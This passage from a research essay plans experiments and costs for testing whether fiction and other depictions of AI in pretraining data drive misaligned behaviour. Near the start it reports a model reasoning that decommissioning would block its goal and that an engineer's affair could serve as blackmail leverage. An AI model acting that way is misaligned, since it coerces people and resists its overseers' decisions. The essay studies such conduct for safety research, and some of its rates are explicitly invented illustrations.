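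The effect of the positive stories doesn't show where the behaviour came from either, because a remedy can work without undoing the original cause. The comparison model received no stories, and good examples could help whatever the source of the bad expectations. Training on ethical advice also lowered misconduct, but that doesn't imply that Claude learned blackmail from advice texts.

The model's written reasoning is just as ambiguous. In an example Anthropic published, the model wrote that being decommissioned would stop it from serving its assigned goal, and that it could use an engineer's affair as leverage. An AI in a novel might reason this way, but so might a model that has simply worked out how to pursue the goal in its instructions.

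No arm of the experiment removed science fiction. The blocklist of Tice and colleagues removed it along with most other text about AI, so the improvement can't be credited specifically to removing fiction. The ranking with Hal at the top is perhaps the best direct evidence for the claim, though it concerns a different model and a much milder act than blackmail.

Before any retraining, researchers could give the model the same scenario with a human employee facing dismissal in place of an AI facing replacement. If the human character used blackmail as often as an AI with an unfamiliar name, the model's predictions of blackmail would probably not be specific to AIs. Researchers could also rank pretraining documents by their influence on the blackmail transcripts and compare the average influence of science fiction, news, safety research and stories about people.

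To isolate the effect of science fiction, they would then train one model without fiction about AIs and another without non-fiction about AIs, replacing the removed text with other text of the same kind. Both models should lose the same number of tokens and receive the same post-training. If Anthropic is right, removing the fiction should reduce misconduct more than removing the non-fiction, and the difference should be largest when the AI isn't called Claude. If most of the misconduct comes from stories about cornered humans, neither filter will reduce it much.

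## Cost, statistical power and what a null result can show

Attribution scores can suggest which labels are worth testing, but testing a label still requires training models. Tice and colleagues estimate that one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 GPU hours to train, including post-training. At their assumed price of $1.75 per GPU hour, that comes to $35,000. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model ten times the size, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about $3.5 million.

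### The price of testing five attributes

A factorial experiment covers every combination of the attributes under study. The five-attribute scheme doesn't quite allow this, because an AI can't be punished for misconduct it didn't commit. One fix is to replace the fifth attribute with "the AI's choice brings it some bad consequence", which can also be true of an honest AI, such as one whose owners scrap it for reporting a fault. This gives 2⁵ = 32 types of document. Training three models on each type, with different seeds, would take 96 runs and cost $3.36 million. The runs would take about ten months on the 256-GPU cluster that Tice and colleagues used.

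Each of these runs contributes to every comparison. The main effect of fiction is its average effect across all the other attributes. To estimate it, the researcher compares the 48 models that received fiction with the 48 that didn't. The researcher then regroups the same 96 models to estimate the main effect of narrated reasons. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* recommends such designs because testing a therapy's components in separate experiments often takes many more participants.

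A fractional factorial experiment leaves out some of the types. With three seeds, a half fraction (16 types) costs $1.68 million and a quarter fraction (8 types) costs $0.84 million. The savings grow with the number of attributes. *Key nutritional factors and interactions during larval development of pikeperch (Sander lucioperca)* tested eight nutrients with 16 diets instead of the 256 in a full factorial.

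The drawback is that some effects cannot be told apart. Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when an AI's conduct matters more if the text gives its reasons. The best half fraction for estimating main effects keeps the 16 types with an odd number of "yes" labels. It includes the types of the ship story (five "yes" labels) and the hospital report (one), but not that of the engineer's post (two). In this design, each main effect is inseparable from the interaction among the other four attributes, and each two-way interaction from the interaction among the other three. Interactions among four attributes are probably small, so the estimates of main effects should be fairly reliable.

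A quarter fraction confounds every main effect with at least one two-way interaction, which is much more serious. In the version below, the text gives the AI's reasons only when the labels for conduct and fiction match, and the bad consequence occurs only when the labels for conduct and main character match. The misalignment rates are invented for a case where fiction has no effect and conduct matters only when the text gives reasons.

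| Misaligned conduct | Fiction | AI as main character | Reasons narrated | Bad consequence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 44% |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no | 44% |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | 40% |
| yes | no | no | no | no | 40% |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | 40% |
| no | yes | no | no | yes | 40% |
| no | no | yes | yes | no | 36% |
| no | no | no | yes | yes | 36% |

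The four fiction types average 42% and the other four average 38%. The interaction between conduct and reasons causes this 4-point difference, but in this design it looks like an effect of fiction. The design also can't separate the effect of reasons from the interaction between conduct and fiction, the effect of main character from the interaction between conduct and bad consequence, or the effect of bad consequence from the interaction between conduct and main character. The main effect of conduct can't be separated from two interactions, one between fiction and reasons and the other between main character and bad consequence.

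*The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments* describes fractional designs as appropriate only when interactions are negligible compared with main effects. That assumption is risky for AI depictions. Whether misaligned fiction and misaligned news can share a label depends partly on an interaction, so a quarter fraction would be a poor way to test it.

### How much training runs vary

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how much scores vary when only the seed changes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with spikes in training loss and sudden drops in performance. That is two bad runs out of 50. At the same rate, an experiment with four arms and one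 run per arm would have about a 15% chance of including at least one bad run. Researchers can check for such runs by looking for spikes in the training loss.

Models with similar accuracy also gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between seeds settled at a κ of about 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For two models that each choose the misaligned option half the time, a κ of 0.5 would mean they disagree on a quarter of the questions. A result from one scenario could therefore differ between seeds even if the average over thousands of questions barely changed.

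Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias. In this respect, a misalignment rate may be more like those measures than like accuracy on science questions.

Tice and colleagues cite this work to defend using single runs, but its largest model is about a seventeenth the size of theirs. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is a closer match. The researchers trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial parameters. The standard deviation of the final scores ranged from about 0.1 points on some large benchmarks to 2 points on one with 100 questions. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) also varied the data order and found standard deviations of up to 2 points in 1-billion-parameter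 models.

On PIQA, a test of everyday physical tasks, the scores of Madaan and colleagues' ten models had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Different initial parameters are therefore unlikely to explain the 11-point PIQA gap between Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model and the one trained on aligned text throughout. Data order and post-training remain possible causes, because Madaan and colleagues kept the data order fixed and tested base models. The synthetic text itself could also have caused the gap.

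No published work appears to report how much misalignment rates vary between seeds in models trained from scratch, so the calculations below assume a standard deviation of 3 points, somewhat higher than most of these benchmark figures.

Testing more prompt wordings on a single training run doesn't measure how much scores vary between runs. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and 4 points between wordings. With one run and eight wordings, the error bar over wordings is 4/√8, or about 1.4 points, but the total uncertainty for that arm is √(3² + 1.4²), or about 3.3 points. With 100 wordings, the error bar shrinks to 0.4 points, but the total uncertainty is still about 3 points.

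*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar problem with the error bar that reflects the limited number of test questions. The researchers repeated identical fine-tuning with new seeds and found that results varied between runs by about twice this error bar. They call the repeated runs a control condition because these runs show the range of results from "doing nothing at all".

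### How many seeds a comparison needs

If runs have a standard deviation of σ, detecting a difference of δ between two arms takes about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² runs per arm.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With σ = 3 and δ = 5, n is 5.6, so each arm needs six seeds. The twelve runs would cost $420,000.

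A failure to find a difference can have several causes, so merging two categories requires an equivalence test. The researcher starts by assuming that the effects differ by at least some margin m, chosen in advance, and checks whether the results rule this out. To do this, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −m and m.

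Suppose two arms with seven seeds each have average misalignment rates of 21% and 22%, and the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points. The standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2/7), or 1.6 points, and the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.6 points. This is within a margin of 5 points in either direction, so the two arms count as equivalent. With one run per arm, the interval would extend 7 points either side of the observed difference, so even identical scores couldn't establish equivalence. The nearly equal chat scores in OpenAI's experiment have this problem if its runs vary by a similar amount.

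For 80% power when the true difference is zero, an equivalence test needs

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² σ²/m² runs per arm.

That gives seven seeds for a margin of 5 points. If the true difference is 2 points, still well within the margin, it takes 13. Smaller differences and margins quickly become unaffordable:

| Difference or margin (points) | Seeds per arm to detect the difference | Seeds per arm to show equivalence | Cost of showing equivalence |
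|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | $0.49 million |
| 3 | 16 | 18 | $1.26 million |
| 2 | 36 | 39 | $2.73 million |
| 1 | 142 | 155 | $10.85 million |

Both formulas are normal approximations that treat σ as known. Estimating it from the same few runs adds about one seed per arm.

The rule for merging categories also requires similar effects on every disposition of interest. If an experiment has 80% power for each of four dispositions and the results are independent, all four tests will succeed only 41% of the time, even when the categories are equivalent. Raising the chance that all four succeed to 80% takes ten seeds per arm instead of seven.

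A factorial experiment can meet some of these requirements with fewer runs per attribute. A half fraction with one run of each type costs $560,000 and compares eight models with eight others for every main effect, which is enough for a difference or margin of 5 points. But the researcher cannot directly measure variation between seeds without repeated runs, so they should repeat at least a few types.

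More sensitive measurements could also help. Instead of counting how often a model chooses the misaligned option, a researcher can record the probability it gives that option. Madaan and colleagues found that continuous measures like this varied much less between seeds, relative to their average. But they may also respond less to a change in the data, so the contrast may not be clearer. Magnusson and colleagues tested this more directly and found that continuous measures in small models were at least as good as accuracy for predicting which dataset would perform better at a larger model size. The raw probabilities of answers, with no penalty for probability on wrong answers, helped most. A misalignment rate depends on a comparison between two options, so the gain may be smaller there.

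### Untested categories

Researchers mostly test broad categories because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The 36-point effect of aligned text on the base models was large enough to detect in a single run. A finer distinction, such as whether the narrator approves of the AI's conduct, might change the misalignment rate by only 2 points, and a proper test of it would cost millions of dollars.

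Developers then have no evidence about whether these finer categories matter. One keeps them because no experiment has counted against them, while another drops them because no experiment supports them.

A report on a labelling scheme should distinguish between a category that nobody has tested, one whose test was inconclusive, and one whose effect is equivalent to zero within a stated margin. Only the last should be called irrelevant. If the interval for an effect runs from −3 to 7 points, for example, the category could be harmless or matter a good deal, so the report should give the interval instead of writing "no significant effect".

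Labelling errors make fine distinctions even harder to test. If they shrink a 5-point contrast to 2.5 points, detecting it takes 23 seeds per arm instead of six. The 34 extra runs across the two arms would cost $1.19 million, which could be spent on a lot of careful relabelling instead.

### Cheaper substitutes

Testing all 32 types takes the least compute if every run starts from the same finished base model. If each branch were as long as Tice and colleagues' continued pretraining, at 1 billion tokens, the 96 branches would use under a fifth of the 550 billion tokens in a single full run. Each branch also needs post-training, which took about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and about 30 GPU hours of preference tuning. Including post-training, the whole set would take roughly as much compute as training one model from scratch.

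The documents might be a larger expense. At half a billion tokens for each type, the developer would need 16 billion tokens of synthetic text, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion for their whole study. Smaller doses would reduce the amount needed.

Late branches measure only the effects of text added late in training. These can be the opposite of the effects of text added throughout, as happened with misaligned documents after post-training. The branches also come from one pretraining run, so their scores will probably vary less than those of models trained separately. If that run was an outlier, all 96 branches would share its peculiarities.

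Another option is to train much smaller models. By the usual estimate, one run of Tice and colleagues' model takes about as much compute as 1,700 runs of a 150-million-parameter model on 15 billion tokens. Magnusson and colleagues tested how well results from small models predict results from larger ones, using 25 datasets and 14 model sizes. In about 80% of pairs of datasets, the one that ranked higher at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

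At 80% accuracy, about 60 of the 300 pairs are in the wrong order. Predictions were better when scores differed widely between datasets and little between runs. Fine label distinctions will usually produce closely spaced scores, so small models may be least reliable for the categories that are hardest to test at full size.

Some benchmarks showed no useful signal until models reached a certain amount of compute, and tests of AI depictions could have a similar threshold. Before trusting a null result from a small model, the developer should check that that model responds to a contrast already known to matter in the larger model, such as aligned versus misaligned conduct.

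Researchers can also train models on many random mixes and fit an equation such as

score = b₀ + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …,

where each w is the share of one category in a mix and each b is an estimate of that category's effect. *Datamodels* (2022) used a related method for image classifiers, predicting their outputs from which examples were in the training set. Averaged over many runs, the outputs for new random subsets matched the predictions almost perfectly. *RegMix* (2024) treats the choice of pretraining data for language models as a regression problem.

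The equation assumes that effects are linear and additive. Under the invented dose curve for stories about well-behaved AIs, the misalignment rate is 45% with no stories and 8.6% when they make up 0.2% of the tokens. A straight line between those points predicts about 27% at 0.1%, but the curve gives about 12%. Researchers can add terms for curves and interactions, but each extra term requires more runs. An equation that predicts well on new random subsets may still predict poorly when a developer removes a whole category, because random subsets rarely leave one out.

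Rare categories are also hard to study because their share may barely vary between mixes. In eight of the mixes that *RegMix* lists, the share of general web pages ranges from 3% to 55%, but the share of Enron emails rounds to zero in all eight. A researcher could learn almost nothing about the emails from a regression on those mixes. AI depictions are also a small part of ordinary data, so the researcher would have to vary their share deliberately.

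### A staged protocol

A developer can combine the cheap methods with a few expensive runs. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy to adapt cognitive processing therapy (CPT MOST)* describes a precedent from psychotherapy research, a framework that uses factorial experiments to select the components of a treatment and get as much information as possible from limited resources. For the five-attribute scheme, the developer should first choose a margin, a main test and the other dispositions of interest. *Reduce or not reduce*, a guide to planning animal studies, likewise bases the number of subjects on a primary endpoint specified in advance.

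To audit the labels, careful readers relabel about 200 documents from each side of every attribute. If 90% of the labels in a sample are correct, the estimate for the full set has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The developer can also compare the labels with attribution scores to look for an attribute that the scheme has missed.

To screen with late branches, the developer trains three base models from scratch with different seeds and makes one branch of each of the 32 types from each model. Using three base models keeps the results from depending on just one. The base models cost about $105,000 and the 96 branches about $35,000. If the branches vary by 3 points, the 90% interval for a main effect extends about 1 point either side of the estimate. A few extra branches should use neutral text about AI and documents with a known effect, to check that the test can detect a change.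 The therapy researchers allowed a 10% false-alarm rate when screening so that they wouldn't rule out a useful component too early, and the same choice makes sense here.

If two attributes pass the screen, the developer then tests the effect of dose. For each attribute, it trains late branches at four doses on both sides of the label, with three seeds per combination. These 48 branches would cost roughly $15,000.

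The final experiment should train models from scratch, because branches started late in training can miss the effects of early text. For the same reason, it should test one attribute that the screen suggested merging, alongside one that it suggested keeping. Two attributes make four combinations, and training four seeds of each takes 16 runs and costs $560,000. Each main effect is then estimated by comparing eight models with the other eight. People who haven't seen the labels write the tests.

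| Stage | Merge the two sides of a label | Split a category | Keep the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Careful readers can't tell the two sides apart | The errors cluster in one recognisable kind of document | Readers confirm most labels on both sides |
| Late branches | The intervals for the main effect and its interactions lie within the margin on every disposition (provisional) | The effect differs between subtypes, such as fiction and news, by more than the margin | The effect exceeds the margin, or the interval is too wide to decide |
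| Doses | The two curves stay within the margin at every dose the developer might use | The curves separate for only one subtype | The curves separate at a dose the developer might use |
| From scratch | The interval lies within the margin on every held-out test | The effect appears in only one of the combinations | The effect exceeds the margin on held-out tests |

Computing for the four stages would cost about $715,000, compared with $3.36 million for running the full experiment from scratch. That excludes the cost of writing and labelling documents and running the tests.

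An effect might also change direction between late branches and full runs. The developer should then keep the label and record the training stage with it, because the same documents could be worth removing from one stage and leaving in another. If the final interval is still too wide to decide, the category remains unresolved, and the developer has to weigh the cost of more runs against the cost of continuing to annotate it.
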